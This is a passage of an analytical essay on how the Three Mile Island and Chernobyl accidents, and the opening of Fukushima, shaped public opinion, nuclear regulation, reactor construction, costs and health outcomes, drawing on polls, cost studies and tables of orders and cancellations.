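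A film had already given many Americans a way to understand the accident. *The China Syndrome*, which opened on 16 March, is about a near-meltdown and a utility's attempt to cover it up. In the film, plant operators misjudge the water level because of a faulty gauge, and a character warns that a meltdown could make an area "the size of Pennsylvania" permanently uninhabitable. Reporters immediately compared the accident to the film. In the first week, the television networks devoted about 40% of their evening news to the accident.

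The film probably increased the alarm, but its effect is impossible to separate from that of the official confusion. A utility that reassured people and then had to correct itself would have lost their trust even without the film.

### What the polls found

Secondary accounts of public opinion differ, mostly because they use different polls for before and after the accident. The most useful series comes from the pollster Louis Harris, who asked whether people favoured building more nuclear plants. ABC News/Washington Post's *Opposition to Nuclear Power Spikes* (2011) reprints several of his results. Resources' *Public Opinion and Nuclear Power Before and After Three Mile Island*, a 1980 review of more than forty polls, covers other months, but for those it gives only the gap between supporters and opponents.

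| Harris poll | Favour (%) | Oppose (%) | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 1976 | 61 | 22 | 39 |
| October 1978 | | | 26 |
| 5 April 1979 | 52 | 42 | 10 |
| 9 April 1979 | 47 | 45 | 2 |
| 15 April 1979 | 44 | 43 | 1 |
| 22 May 1979 | 52 | 42 | 10 |
| August 1979 | | | 19 |
| January 1980 | | | 12 |
| November 1980 | 47 | 47 | 0 |

The accident clearly hurt nuclear power in the polls, but opinion had already been turning against the technology. The gap between support and opposition shrank by 13 points between July 1976 and October 1978, and another 14 by January 1980. Support recovered quickly in the summer of 1979, then fell again when the official report on the accident came out in October.

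Mixing pollsters also makes the trend harder to measure. In 1976, Harris found supporters ahead by 39 points, while Cambridge Reports found them ahead by only 17, with 48% in favour and 31% against, according to HuffPost's *Energy Solution or Accident Waiting to Happen*. The ABC table has support falling from 47% in November 1980 to 27% in April 1983. Some of this apparent delayed fall may come from the change of pollster, because the polls from 1983 on are not Harris surveys.

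Opinions about safety barely changed at first. In Harris polls, 64% of respondents called nuclear plants very or somewhat safe in October 1978, and 67% did the week after the accident, though fewer chose "very safe". Opposition to having a plant nearby, which had reached 56% in October 1978, also hardly changed. Resources suggests that people read the accident through their existing views. Supporters noticed that nobody was hurt, and opponents thought only luck had prevented a catastrophe.

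Many people had no firm view, and pollsters could shift opposition by 40 points by changing what a question assumed about safety. Between 67% and 75% approved of halting new plants until safety questions were answered, but only about a quarter would have objected to new licences under stricter standards. Politicians could have read these results as support for a moratorium or for better regulation. A year after the accident, the anti-nuclear campaigner Richard Pollock thought they had done little towards either, and the Christian Science Monitor's *What's happened since TMI* quotes his complaint that it was "almost as if Three Mile Island never occurred".

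### The Kemeny Commission and the NRC

President Carter appointed a twelve-member commission led by John Kemeny, a mathematician and the president of Dartmouth College. It reported in October 1979 that the basic problems lay more with people than with equipment. Regulators and companies had concentrated on large, dramatic failures and neglected the small ones that operators were more likely to face. Operators were poorly trained to handle a slow leak, and nobody made sure that lessons from one plant reached the others. The commission concluded that the accident's main effect on health had been mental stress.

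The commission wanted a single administrator to replace the NRC's five commissioners. Carter kept the commissioners and gave their chairman more power. The commission's members also debated a halt to new construction permits, but no version won a majority. The country did not adopt a legal moratorium, despite a scandal, a ready proposal and considerable public support.

The NRC nonetheless imposed new requirements for equipment, staffing and operator training, opened an operations centre staffed around the clock, and put at least two resident inspectors at each plant. It also used risk assessments more widely to look for combinations of small failures that could lead to a serious accident. Some of this work had started before the accident. Congress had authorised the resident inspectors in 1977, for instance, and the NRC expanded the programme after the accident. The NRC says the changes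 significantly improved safety, though it is not a neutral judge of its own reforms.

The NRC granted no full-power operating licence between the accident and August 1980, while it decided what to require of new plants. Unit 1 at Three Mile Island, which the accident had not damaged, stayed closed until 1985.

The most disruptive new rule required plants to have workable emergency plans, including evacuation, for the area within about ten miles. These plans usually depended on local governments. At Shoreham, on Long Island, the county decided in 1983 that no plan could work, and the governor of New York agreed. The finished plant, which had cost more than $5 billion, never entered commercial service, and its owner agreed in 1989 to sell it to the state for one dollar. Shoreham is about the clearest case of the accident stopping a reactor, because local opponents would have had much less power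 to block it without the rule.

### How INPO inspects its own members

American nuclear utilities founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) in December 1979, and every company that runs a reactor in the country belongs to it. About every two years, a team of INPO staff and experienced employees from other utilities spends roughly two weeks at a plant, watching operators work, interviewing managers and checking maintenance. The team compares the plant with the industry's best practice, which is usually stricter than the NRC's legal minimum. INPO then rates the plant from 1 (best) to 5.

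INPO cannot fine a company or take away its licence, but *Hostages of Each Other* (Joseph Rees, 1994) describes how it uses peer pressure to get results. INPO announces the ratings at a private meeting of chief executives, so the head of a badly run plant is embarrassed in front of his peers. The other executives have good reason to care, because another serious accident anywhere could lead the public and the NRC to turn against all of them. Federal law also makes reactor owners share the cost of large damage claims from an accident at any plant.

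Insurance adds a financial penalty for poor ratings from INPO. Utilities insure their plants against damage through a mutual insurer that they own, and the insurer considers those ratings when it sets premiums. Three Mile Island had shown how large the losses could be. In one morning, the accident ruined a new plant that had cost about $700 million, and the cleanup took until 1993 and cost about $1 billion.

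INPO faced its hardest test at Peach Bottom, another Pennsylvania plant, which the NRC closed in March 1987 after operators were found asleep on duty. INPO had criticised the plant for years without much effect. After the closure, it wrote to the owner's board that top management was to blame, and senior executives soon left. This is evidence of INPO's power, as Rees argues, but INPO acted most forcefully after the NRC had stepped in, so peer pressure probably works much better when a regulator backs it up.

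American plants became much more reliable. They produced 56% of their maximum possible output in 1980, 66% in 1990 and 88% in 2000. Emergency shutdowns also became far rarer, which suggests better maintenance and steadier operation, and these should make accidents less likely too.

INPO very likely improved safety, but nobody has a good estimate of how much. Every operator joined, so there is no group of similar American plants without INPO to compare. The NRC tightened its own rules at the same time, and later electricity reforms rewarded owners for running their plants more. Davis and Wolfram (2012) compared plants sold or exposed to competitive markets with plants that stayed under traditional regulation, and linked the reforms to a 10% improvement in operating performance. INPO also keeps its ratings confidential, which encourages frankness but prevents most researchers from testing them.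 It also missed serious damage at Davis-Besse, where workers found in 2002 that acid had eaten through the steel lid of the reactor vessel, leaving only a thin inner lining.

### Four ways to date the halt

In 1983 Cohen and Lichter noted in *Nuclear Power* that utilities had ordered no plants since the accident and had cancelled many. They mainly blamed activists, worried citizens and the mass media. The Los Angeles Times (1994) quoted the journalist Henry Fairlie, who thought scare coverage had left American nuclear power "almost paralyzed". Cohen and Lichter are right about the orders and cancellations, but both accounts begin too late. The figures below come from the Energy Information Administration's *Annual Energy Review*. Construction permits roughly count construction starts, and the last column is the running total of completions minus closures.

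| Year | Orders | Construction permits | Cancellations | Reactors in service at year's end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1973 | 42 | 14 | 0 | 42 |
| 1974 | 28 | 23 | 9 | 55 |
| 1975 | 4 | 9 | 13 | 57 |
| 1976 | 3 | 9 | 1 | 63 |
| 1977 | 4 | 15 | 10 | 67 |
| 1978 | 2 | 13 | 13 | 70 |
| 1979 | 0 | 2 | 6 | 69 |
| 1980 | 0 | 0 | 15 | 71 |
| 1981 | 0 | 0 | 9 | 75 |
| 1982 | 0 | 0 | 18 | 78 |
| 1983 | 0 | 0 | 6 | 81 |
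| 1984 | 0 | 0 | 6 | 87 |
| 1985 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 96 |

Measured by orders, the halt in reactor building came in 1975, four years before the accident. Permits suggest 1979, but most of them were for reactors ordered several years earlier, so new projects would soon have run out even without the accident. Completions put the halt later, since the number of reactors in service kept growing until 1990, when it reached 112. In 1999, the Los Angeles Times article *U.S. Is Increasingly Ambivalent Toward Nuclear Power, Poll Says* reported that industry officials were describing the decade as good times, with more than 100 plants running at record efficiency and no new order in over twenty years.

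Cancellations are the best evidence that the accident had an effect, but they rose only modestly. Utilities cancelled 46 reactors from 1974 to 1978 and 54 from 1979 to 1983. They lost more on the later cancellations because more of the plants were partly built. Utilities eventually cancelled all 41 reactors they had ordered after 1973, so the last American order of the century that led to a working reactor came more than five years before Three Mile Island.

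The accident might still have prevented a recovery in reactor orders, but a strong recovery would have needed a new reason to build, and there was little sign of one in the 1980s. Utilities ordered 13 reactors from 1975 to 1978, about three a year, and later canceled all of them. At that rate they would have ordered around 35 more by the end of 1990, and there is little reason to think those would have fared much better.

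### Demand and borrowing costs before 1979

Utilities had ordered more reactors than they turned out to need. *Measuring the Impacts of Nuclear Accidents on Energy Policy* (Csereklyei, 2013) cites annual growth of 6 to 7% in demand for round-the-clock power during the 1960s. At 7% a year, demand doubles in a decade. But the oil crisis of 1973–74 raised energy prices, customers used less, and American electricity generation grew by only about a quarter between 1973 and 1983. A utility that had planned to double its capacity over that decade needed only about a quarter of the extra plants.

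In *Nuclear Plant Cancellations* (1983), the Energy Information Administration found that utilities most often blamed lower demand forecasts for cancelling plants, and also had trouble raising money. Their explanation is more credible because the accident would have been a more convenient excuse.

Inflation and interest rates were also rising. They hurt nuclear plants more than most power plants because almost all of a nuclear plant's cost comes before it sells any electricity, and delay makes this worse. The table below shows the final cost of an imaginary plant that needs $1 billion of construction work, with spending spread evenly over the construction period and interest added until the plant opens.

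| Construction time | Interest at 8% | Interest at 12% |
|---|---|---|
| 6 years | $1.27 billion | $1.43 billion |
| 12 years | $1.64 billion | $2.13 billion |

The higher rate alone adds $160 million, and the longer schedule alone adds $370 million. Together they add $860 million, which is $330 million more than the sum of the two separate effects. There is no correct way to divide that $330 million between the economy and the regulators, so any precise estimate of the share of costs due to post-accident rules is suspect.

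Csereklyei reports Bernard Cohen's view that stagflation and high interest rates had started the decline in reactor building and Three Mile Island only completed it. Her own results support this only partly. Across 31 countries, she found that the accident had no worldwide effect on reactor building, but she also found no significant effect from interest rates or inflation. That may be because governments in many countries financed reactors themselves. American utilities had to persuade investors and state regulators, who had become wary by 1979.

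Safety and environmental rules had also grown stricter well before the accident. A federal court ruled in 1971 that regulators must properly review each plant's environmental effects, and a serious fire at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama led to new fire-protection rules after 1975. In *Power Plant Cost Escalation* (1981), Charles Komanoff found that construction costs, adjusted for inflation, rose by 142% for nuclear plants and 68% for coal plants completed between 1971 and 1978. He attributed much of the nuclear increase to regulators trying to keep the total risk from rising as the number of reactors grew.

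### What the cost studies can settle

In *Historical construction costs of global nuclear power reactors*, Lovering, Yip and Nordhaus (2016) gathered overnight costs, which exclude interest, for 349 reactors in seven countries, more than half of all those built. Costs rose about 23% a year for American reactors begun between 1967 and 1972 and finished before the accident. For those begun between 1968 and 1978 and finished after it, costs rose 5 to 10% a year, though from a higher starting point.

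So costs rose fastest before Three Mile Island. However, the comparison sorts reactors partly by how quickly utilities finished them. A plant begun in 1970 and still unfinished in 1979 was probably already in trouble, so its higher cost is not all due to the new rules. The second group also leaves out plants that utilities abandoned because they became too expensive, which makes costs seem to have risen less after the accident than they did.

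The study argued more broadly that nuclear costs do not have to rise, because French costs rose much more slowly than American ones and South Korean costs fell. Koomey, Hultman and Grubler (2017) replied that the overnight measure hides the real cost of building reactors, and that the early American demonstration plants make the long-run trend misleading. They also objected that the South Korean figures lacked independent verification. Gilbert, Sovacool, Johnstone and Stirling (2017) likewise objected to leaving out interest and overruns. Lovering, Nordhaus and Yip (2017) answered that interest rates differ so much between countries and decades that including them would obscure changes in the plants themselves.

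The two sides are measuring different things. Overnight cost is better for judging whether builders became more efficient, but much worse for measuring what the accident did, because one of the accident's main effects was delay. The imaginary plant above has an overnight cost of $1 billion in all four cases, although a utility that paid $2.13 billion for it might have gone bankrupt.

In *Sources of Cost Overrun in Nuclear Power Plant Construction*, Eash-Gates and colleagues (2020) used detailed cost accounts to identify which items made a standard American reactor design more expensive between 1976 and 1987. More than half of the increase came from "soft" costs, such as engineering services and the supervision of workers, rather than hardware. They also modelled the cost of the containment building, the thick shell that had held at Three Mile Island, which more than doubled between 1976 and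 2017. Safety rules explained only part of that increase, and falling productivity on construction sites explained much of the rest. In recent projects, workers installed materials at rates up to 13 times lower than the industry expected.

These results weaken the idea that regulators made reactors too expensive to compete by demanding more steel and concrete, but regulation could still have raised costs in other ways. If a new rule takes effect when a plant is half built, engineers have to redo drawings and crews have to wait or tear out finished work, and much of that expense appears as engineering, supervision or low productivity. The study covers the years before and after the accident, but it cannot show how much of the soft cost would have arisen without the new rules.

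The accident probably had little effect on new orders but considerably affected plants already under construction. It delayed them when borrowing was unusually expensive and gave opponents, such as those on Long Island, new ways to stop them. About fifty reactors still opened after March 1979. Without the accident, more would have opened, and sooner, but utilities would still have entered the 1980s with almost no new orders and many unfinished plants they could not afford.

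### Coal in the Tennessee Valley

The Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA), a federal power company, closed its Browns Ferry and Sequoyah nuclear plants in 1985 because of safety problems. In *Impacts of nuclear plant shutdown on coal-fired power generation and infant health*, Severnini (2017) found that TVA's coal plants replaced the lost electricity almost one for one. Coal burning rose a lot in some counties and little in others, so he could compare the two groups before and after the closures.

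Particle pollution rose in the counties where coal burning increased most. Babies born there afterwards weighed less, by about 130 grams in the worst-affected area, around the Paradise plant in Kentucky. Low birth weight is associated with poorer health and lower earnings, so closing the reactors appears to have harmed these children. But the largest effect comes from a small number of places, where a local change unrelated to the power plants could have affected the result, and Severnini says only that infant health "may have" deteriorated.

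The link to Three Mile Island is also indirect. The closures came six years later, and TVA had serious management problems of its own, including at Browns Ferry, the site of the 1975 fire. The tougher inspections after Three Mile Island probably made regulators and TVA less willing to keep such plants running.

Whether the closures were an overreaction depends on how dangerous the five reactors were. By 1985 American reactors had run for a total of about 1,000 years, and Three Mile Island was the only meltdown of its scale. At that rate, closing five reactors for three years would have about a 1.5% chance of preventing such a meltdown, and Three Mile Island had harmed few people, if any. If TVA's plants were no worse than average, the extra coal smoke almost certainly did more harm than the closures prevented. But the plants may have been much worse, because TVA could not show in 1985 that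 some of their safety equipment would work in an accident.

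## Chernobyl: two treaties and a worldwide slowdown

Three Mile Island harmed few people, if any, and no government signed a treaty because of it. Seven years later, the accident at Chernobyl spread fallout across Europe, and governments agreed on two conventions within five months. The number of working reactors in the world, which had risen steeply since the 1960s, also began to level off. The accident clearly led to the conventions, but how much it contributed to the slowdown is harder to know, because construction starts had been falling since 1977.

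### The explosion and the Soviet silence

The Chernobyl plant in northern Ukraine used RBMK reactors, a Soviet design that could make plutonium for bombs as well as electricity. In most reactors, water both cools the core and slows the neutrons that keep the chain reaction going, so the reaction dies away if the water boils off. An RBMK used graphite to slow the neutrons, and its water mostly absorbed them, so boiling sped up the reaction. The reactor also had no proper containment building. According to Csereklyei, the reactor was so tall that adding a containment building would have doubled the cost.

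On 25 April 1986 operators began lowering the power of Unit 4 for a safety test. They wanted to know whether a turbine still spinning after a shutdown could run the cooling pumps for the 30 to 50 seconds before the diesel generators took over. The grid controllers in Kiev asked them to keep supplying electricity, so the reactor ran at half power for hours, and xenon, a by-product that absorbs neutrons, built up in the core. When the operators cut power again, it fell to about 1% of normal. They should have stopped then, but they pulled out almost all the control rods, which slow the reaction, to bring the power back up.

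Early on 26 April the operators started the test. The flow of cooling water dropped, the water boiled and the power surged. They pressed the emergency button, but the control rods moved slowly, and their graphite ends made the surge worse at first. Two explosions blew off the reactor's cover, and the graphite in the core burned for about ten days. Soviet engineers had known about the fault in the rods since 1983. Lyman (2026), in *Why Is the US So Anxious to Unlearn the Lessons*, lists the reactor's design and the operators' conduct among the causes, but puts secrecy above them.

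About 30 workers and firefighters died within months, and the authorities eventually moved more than 300,000 people from their homes. Scientific American's *Chernobyl Didn't Kill Nuclear Power* cites an estimate of tens of thousands of cancers across Europe over 80 years. Apart from thyroid cancer near the plant, these are too few to detect against the normal cancer rate.

Soviet officials told local residents nothing for 36 hours. On 28 April workers at Forsmark, a Swedish nuclear plant more than 1,000 kilometres away, measured abnormal radiation, and Sweden pressed Moscow for an explanation. Moscow admitted the accident that day but played it down, and gave a full account only in late August, at a meeting in Vienna. By then rain had brought fallout down on Scandinavia, the Alps and Britain. The British government restricted sales from nearly 10,000 farms with more than four million sheep,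 and lifted the last restrictions in 2012.

### Two conventions in five months

The Soviet Union broke no nuclear treaty by staying silent, because none required a country to warn its neighbours about a reactor accident. The IAEA had published guidelines on reporting accidents and on emergency help in 1984 and 1985, but they were voluntary. On 14 May 1986 the Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, proposed an international warning system. Government experts met in Vienna that summer to draft two treaties, and the IAEA's members adopted both on 26 September.

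The Convention on Early Notification applies when an accident releases radioactive material that crosses or may cross a border and could affect another country's safety. The country where the accident occurs must immediately tell the IAEA and the states that might be affected what happened, when and where. It must then supply the information they need to protect their people, such as the size of the release and the weather. The Convention on Assistance lets a country that needs help ask other members or the IAEA for experts and equipment. A government that receives a request must say promptly whether it can help and on what terms, but it may refuse.

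Both conventions are limited. The country that had the accident decides whether the release is serious enough to report. Countries don't have to report accidents with nuclear weapons, although the five nuclear powers of the time said they would do so voluntarily. Neither convention sets safety standards for reactors, provides for plant inspections or requires a country to pay for damage abroad, and the Soviet Union never compensated the Swedish or British farmers.

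The conventions are confidence-building measures, like the hotline and the 1971 agreement on nuclear accidents, and they did not stop anyone from building or running a reactor. They share one strength with the 1963 test ban, because other countries can detect violations from their own territory. The detection at Forsmark had just shown how soon a large release becomes known abroad, so a government has little to gain from hiding one.

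The Option Space, the newsletter that proposed the five conditions for an international agreement, credits the speed mainly to the IAEA, which had both technical experts and treaty lawyers. Without it, governments would have had to agree first on who should host the talks. By comparison, the treaty banning landmines took 14 months even with unusually fast diplomacy.

The IAEA surely saved time, but the content of the conventions probably mattered more to how quickly governments agreed. Governments give up almost nothing by promising to notify their neighbours of an accident. The same agency, with the same members, did not produce a binding treaty on reactor safety until 1994, and even that treaty relies on governments reviewing one another's reports. After Chernobyl, governments turned voluntary guidelines into law within months, but they remained unwilling to let outsiders decide how they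 should build their plants.

### Refits and the World Association of Nuclear Operators

The Soviet Union repaired its RBMK reactors and kept using them. Engineers added neutron absorbers to the cores, used richer fuel to compensate, and made the emergency rods faster. New rules forbade operators to run a reactor for long below 700 megawatts of heat, the range in which Unit 4 had become unstable. Csereklyei warns that operators could lose part of the benefit if they used the richer fuel to refuel less often, and that safety still depends heavily on the staff. Eleven RBMKs were running when she wrote in 2013. Chernobyl's other three reactors also went back into service, and Ukraine did not close the last one until December 2000.

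In May 1989 reactor operators from both blocs founded the World Association of Nuclear Operators (WANO) in Moscow. They modelled it on INPO, which American utilities had set up after Three Mile Island. WANO sends teams of experienced staff from other companies to review plants, collects performance data and holds conferences. This was a large change for Soviet operators, who had kept their accidents from one another.

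The company that ran Fukushima was a member of WANO, but the organization has less power over its members than INPO does, because no international regulator can close a plant that ignores WANO.

### Construction starts in 31 countries

According to Scientific American, about 20 new reactors a year came into service worldwide in the 15 years before Chernobyl, but five years after the accident the number had fallen to four. Most reactors that would have opened in 1991 needed to be under construction by about 1985, so much of the drop must come from decisions governments and utilities made before the accident.

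Csereklyei avoided this problem by using construction starts, measured by capacity, in 31 countries from 1965 to 2009. She predicted each country's starts from its starts and energy use the year before, then checked whether building fell below the prediction after each accident. Chernobyl, unlike Three Mile Island, greatly reduced construction starts worldwide.

She also estimated how long the effect lasted in each country by choosing the length that best fitted the country's record. By this method, the effect of Chernobyl ended in China in 1995, India in 1999 and South Korea in 2005. In Belgium, Canada, France, Germany, Mexico and South Africa, it continued until her data ended. Japan showed no negative effect. She found no link between the length of the effect and the distance from a country's capital to the plant.

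Csereklyei concludes that an accident's effect can wear off after ten to thirty years. Her data cover only 23 years after Chernobyl, so the thirty-year figure is partly a guess. Some of the national results also have more ordinary explanations. France already got 65 to 70% of its electricity from reactors by the mid-1980s and needed few more. China had barely begun to build in 1986, so what looks like the end of the effect there may just be the start of its nuclear programme.

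Her main estimate, that countries would have started 82% more capacity a year without Chernobyl, is unreliable. In more than half of her observations, a country started no reactors that year. Her formula takes the logarithm of capacity plus one megawatt, which makes the step from no reactor to one 1,000-megawatt reactor count about ten times as much as the step from one such reactor to two. The result is therefore better evidence of how often countries started building than of how much they built. She also tried 30,504 combinations of lengths for each country and kept the best, which makes any effect look more certain than it is. But she used the same method for Three Mile Island and found no effect, so the contrast between the two accidents is worth taking seriously.

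When she allowed for a steady downward trend in starts over the whole period, the estimated effect of Chernobyl shrank by about a third but remained clear. By this estimate, the accident worsened a decline that was already under way and caused only part of the slowdown people blame on it.

Matthew Fuhrmann's *Splitting Atoms* (2012), as Csereklyei summarises it, found that both Three Mile Island and Chernobyl reduced reactor construction. Fuhrmann used a logit model to estimate the chance that a country would build a reactor, allowing for wealth, dependence on imported energy and several other influences. The studies agree about Chernobyl but differ over Three Mile Island. Construction starts were already falling by 1979, so the estimate for Three Mile Island depends on how a researcher separates the accident's effect from the existing decline. Csereklyei may also have understated that effect,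 because she left out nearly all the plants that utilities abandoned after the accident.

Neither study is much evidence about the Soviet Union, which collapsed soon after the accident. Russia began no new plant for twenty years, but energy use in the former Eastern bloc also fell sharply after about 1990, so the region needed fewer plants. The Nation's *30 Years After the Chernobyl Meltdown* recounts that opposition to reactors was strong in Ukraine in 1989 because it was also opposition to Moscow. After independence, Ukraine was poor and short of energy, and it came to rely on reactors for more than half of its electricity. The Kennan Institute remarks that the countries closest to Chernobyl seem to have been less affected by its memory. That makes sense if governments' decisions depend on what other sources of electricity they have, as well as on fear.

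### The break in democracies

*The Political Economic Determinants of Nuclear Power* (Makarin, Qian and Wang, 2024) makes the bolder claim that Chernobyl stopped the growth of nuclear power mainly in democracies, and that coal, oil and gas interests helped it do so. The study covers the 34 countries that have ever had a nuclear plant. Fifteen of these were democracies in 1985, and they had 294 of the world's 363 reactors. The table shows how the average country's yearly net addition of reactors (completions minus closures) changed after Chernobyl.

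| Method | All 34 countries | 15 democracies | 19 other countries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple comparison | −0.30 | −0.70 | +0.01 |
| Allowing for income | −0.68 | −1.19 | −0.28 |
| Allowing for each country's own trend | −0.61 | −1.01 | −0.30 |

In the simple comparison, growth fell only in democracies. In the other two, it fell everywhere, and the drop was larger in democracies partly because they had been building more reactors. Democracies averaged about 20 reactors each in 1985, while the other countries averaged fewer than four. As a share of those fleets, the drop in the last row is larger outside the democracies (about 8%) than inside them (about 5%). Whether democracies reacted differently therefore depends a lot on the method.

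We should expect some difference, because voters can punish a government for building reactors. In Finland, the share of people with a positive view of nuclear power fell from 35% to 22% after the accident. In *The Electoral Consequences of Nuclear Fallout*, Mehic (2020) compared Swedish municipalities that received different amounts of fallout. After allowing for earlier opinion on nuclear power, he still found that those with more fallout were more likely to vote for the anti-nuclear Greens, who entered parliament in 1988. The amount of fallout depended on where rain fell that week, which was mostly chance, so this is stronger evidence of cause than most of the national comparisons. It also shows that an accident can change votes without lobbying.

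### Campaign money in the United States

Makarin and colleagues studied whether fossil-fuel companies influenced about 37,000 individual votes that members of Congress cast on nuclear bills between 1979 and 2014. They compared each member's votes over time as donations from these companies rose and fell. Before Chernobyl, members did not vote against nuclear power more often when they received more of this money. If anything, they abstained more. After Chernobyl, when members received more, they voted against nuclear power more often and for it less often. The change was largest on close votes, where 40% to 60% voted yes.

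Political donations from fossil-fuel firms also rose relative to those from other firms, by about 40% in the 1985–86 election cycle and 49% over the next decade, though both estimates are statistically weak. The increase came mostly from more firms donating, as existing donors did not clearly give more. Oil prices may also have played a part. They had collapsed after Saudi Arabia tripled its output in 1985, so oil companies might have wanted support in Congress even without the Chernobyl accident.

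Newspapers showed a similar pattern. The researchers collected the three largest daily papers in each state for the six months before and after the accident, and used ChatGPT to sort the articles on nuclear energy by attitude. Papers that had carried more fossil-fuel advertising before April 1986 published more anti-nuclear articles afterwards. The researchers estimated that twice the advertising went with over 20% more of these articles. Fossil-fuel companies did not buy more advertisements after the accident, perhaps because papers sell the space well in advance. Editors may have wanted to please advertisers, or readers in coal and oil states may already have disliked nuclear power, and the study can't fully separate these explanations.

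This is decent evidence that an industry took advantage of a rival's accident, but poor evidence that doing so reduced reactor construction in the United States. Of the 37 bills the researchers classed as directly affecting nuclear development, 15 concerned international agreements, 13 concerned research budgets, and only seven concerned constructing, licensing or closing plants. American utilities had not ordered a reactor since 1978, so by 1986 Congress had no new orders to discourage.

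### Miners' MPs in Britain

In Britain, trade unions could sponsor Labour members of parliament, and the miners' unions had strong reasons to resist nuclear power. They had lost a long strike against Margaret Thatcher's government in 1985, and the government saw reactors as a way to depend less on coal. Makarin and colleagues used software to classify speeches in parliament from 1983 to 1989. After Chernobyl, each member sponsored by the miners gave about one more anti-nuclear speech every eight months than their colleagues did. The average member gave about one such speech every four years.

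The miners' MPs did not talk more about hospitals, health or clean air, so they had probably not become more worried about public safety in general. MPs sponsored by other unions did not show the same change. Only 10% of the anti-nuclear speeches mentioned Chernobyl, while 43% mentioned coal. In the first months after the accident the miners' MPs spoke much like other MPs, and they began to differ in 1987, before a general election. They seem to have been arguing for coal, which the accident had made easier.

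Parliament rarely voted on reactors, so the researchers could not test whether the speeches mattered. The speeches probably had little effect. The government approved a new reactor, Sizewell B, in March 1987. It dropped its plans for more in 1989, as it prepared to sell the electricity industry and private investors did not want to take on the costs of nuclear plants.

### When the missing reactors went missing

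The number of working American reactors kept rising after 1979 only because builders were finishing plants that utilities had ordered by 1973, and it levelled off in the late 1980s when those plants were done. The numbers therefore only appear to support the conclusion of Marginal Revolution's *The Unseen Fallout* (2024), a blog post on the same research, that Chernobyl ended the construction of nuclear plants in the United States and that Three Mile Island, surprisingly, did not.

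The same delay affects the worldwide count. Construction starts began to fall in 1977. If a reactor takes eight or nine years to build, that fall shows up in the number of working reactors in 1985 or 1986, when Makarin and colleagues find their break. Because building times vary, the earlier decline should produce a gradual change rather than the sudden drop in their data. Still, counting only working reactors cannot separate the effect of public fear in 1986 from that of utilities' caution in 1977. Their net count also falls whenever an owner retires an old reactor, as British owners began to do with their earliest ones in the late 1980s.

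Their measure is partly defensible, because Chernobyl could have delayed or stopped plants already under construction, and a count of orders would miss that. *The Political Economic Effect of Chernobyl on Nuclear Energy Investment* (Qian 2023), an earlier version of the work, attributes the slowdown to this kind of delay and finds a larger effect in democracies with large fossil-fuel reserves. But long delays were not new. *Global Divergence in Nuclear Power Plant Construction* (2022) finds that building times have risen in Western countries over the history of the industry while staying short in East Asia, and attributes part of the difference to the power of local governments. The fate of the Shoreham plant on Long Island fits that explanation well.

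Chernobyl's effect is clearest where governments were still deciding on nuclear power in 1986. Finland shelved a planned reactor and did not start another until 2005. Italians voted against nuclear power in 1987, and Italy then closed its plants. The accident probably reduced reactor construction in parts of Western Europe, and perhaps in the Soviet Union, from an already low level. It had very little to do with the halt in American construction, which accounts for a large share of the reactors that Makarin and colleagues count as missing. World nuclear capacity kept rising after 1986, but more slowly (GZERO Media, 2026).

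### Older reactors and 318 million life years

Owners who do not build new reactors tend to keep the old ones. Makarin and colleagues estimate that after Chernobyl the average age of reactors in democracies rose by almost four years relative to reactors elsewhere. Using records of past incidents, they predict that this ageing raised the risk of an accident by roughly a quarter of the average level. The prediction uses only a reactor's age and generation, and not the better training and maintenance that INPO, WANO and the regulators encouraged, so the real risk may well have fallen. Even so, a halt in building also halts the arrival of safer designs.

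Their best-known figure, which Reason's *Nuclear Energy Prevents Air Pollution and Saves Lives* repeated, is that the slowdown led to the loss of 318 million years of life, including 141 million in the United States and 33 million in Britain. To calculate this, they first multiplied the fall of 0.301 reactors a year by 34 countries and 38 years, which gives 389 missing reactors. Then they used satellite measurements to find that haze over the nearest city fell by about a fifth after a nuclear plant opened. Finally, they estimated that the cleaner air from each plant added about 816,000 years of life, and multiplied that by 389.

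Every step adds error, and some of the errors make the total too high. The first step counts reactors, but the second measures what happens when a whole plant opens, and most plants have more than one reactor. At two reactors per plant, the total would be about 159 million. The calculation also counts a reactor missing since 2020 as much as one missing since 1990. A new plant may also replace a coal station far away, as in the Tennessee Valley, where the extra smoke appeared around the coal plants. A large improvement in the air over the city nearest the reactor may therefore have some other cause.

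The researchers say that the estimates "should not be interpreted literally". Their pollution data begin in 2001, so they do not know how much coal a reactor would have replaced in the 1990s. They also leave out the main benefit of having fewer reactors, which is fewer meltdowns, because meltdowns are too rare for them to measure. They therefore decline to say whether the slowdown did more harm than good. Their July 2024 draft, marked preliminary, appears to be the latest public version. In March 2026, Makarin still listed it in *Working Papers and Selected Work in Progress* with a major revision to come.

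A rough calculation can fill in the missing benefit. If the 389 reactors had appeared at a steady rate over 38 years, they would have run for about 7,400 reactor-years. By 1986 the world's reactors had run for roughly 4,000 reactor-years, with one accident on the scale of Chernobyl. At that rate, which overstates the risk of newer designs with containment buildings, the missing reactors would have caused about two more. If each accident led to 50,000 cancers, and each cancer shortened a life by 20 years, the two accidents would have taken 2 million years of life. Even a hundredth of the pollution estimate is larger than that.

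This comparison depends on what replaced the missing reactors, but not on how much of the slowdown Chernobyl caused, because a smaller number of missing reactors would shrink both sides equally. Where utilities burned coal instead, the halt was very probably an overshoot in terms of health. Where demand had stopped growing, nothing replaced the reactors, so there was no extra smoke. A meltdown also does damage that life years don't measure. Containing and cleaning up Chernobyl took more than 500,000 workers and an estimated $68 billion, and in 1991 Belarus was still spending 22% of its national budget on the consequences.

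## Fukushima: the reactor closures in Japan and Germany and what they cost

Fukushima provides better evidence than Chernobyl about the effects of having fewer reactors, because Japan and Germany shut reactors that were already running and researchers could see what replaced them. For Chernobyl, researchers have to guess which power stations the reactors that were never built would have replaced. The closures after Fukushima caused deaths in both countries, through dirtier air in Germany and colder homes in Japan. Judged by deaths alone, the German phase-out very probably went too far, while a temporary shutdown in Japan is easier to defend.

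### The accident

On 11 March 2011 a magnitude 9.0 earthquake struck off the north-east coast of Japan. The Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO) had three reactors running at its Fukushima Daiichi plant, and all three shut down automatically. The earthquake cut the plant off from the grid, so diesel generators powered the cooling systems. Less than an hour later a tsunami about 14 metres high flooded the generators. TEPCO had prepared the site for waves of less than six metres. Once the backup batteries failed too, the fuel in all three reactors melted. Hydrogen from the overheated fuel exploded and wrecked three reactor buildings, including one whose reactor had not been running.

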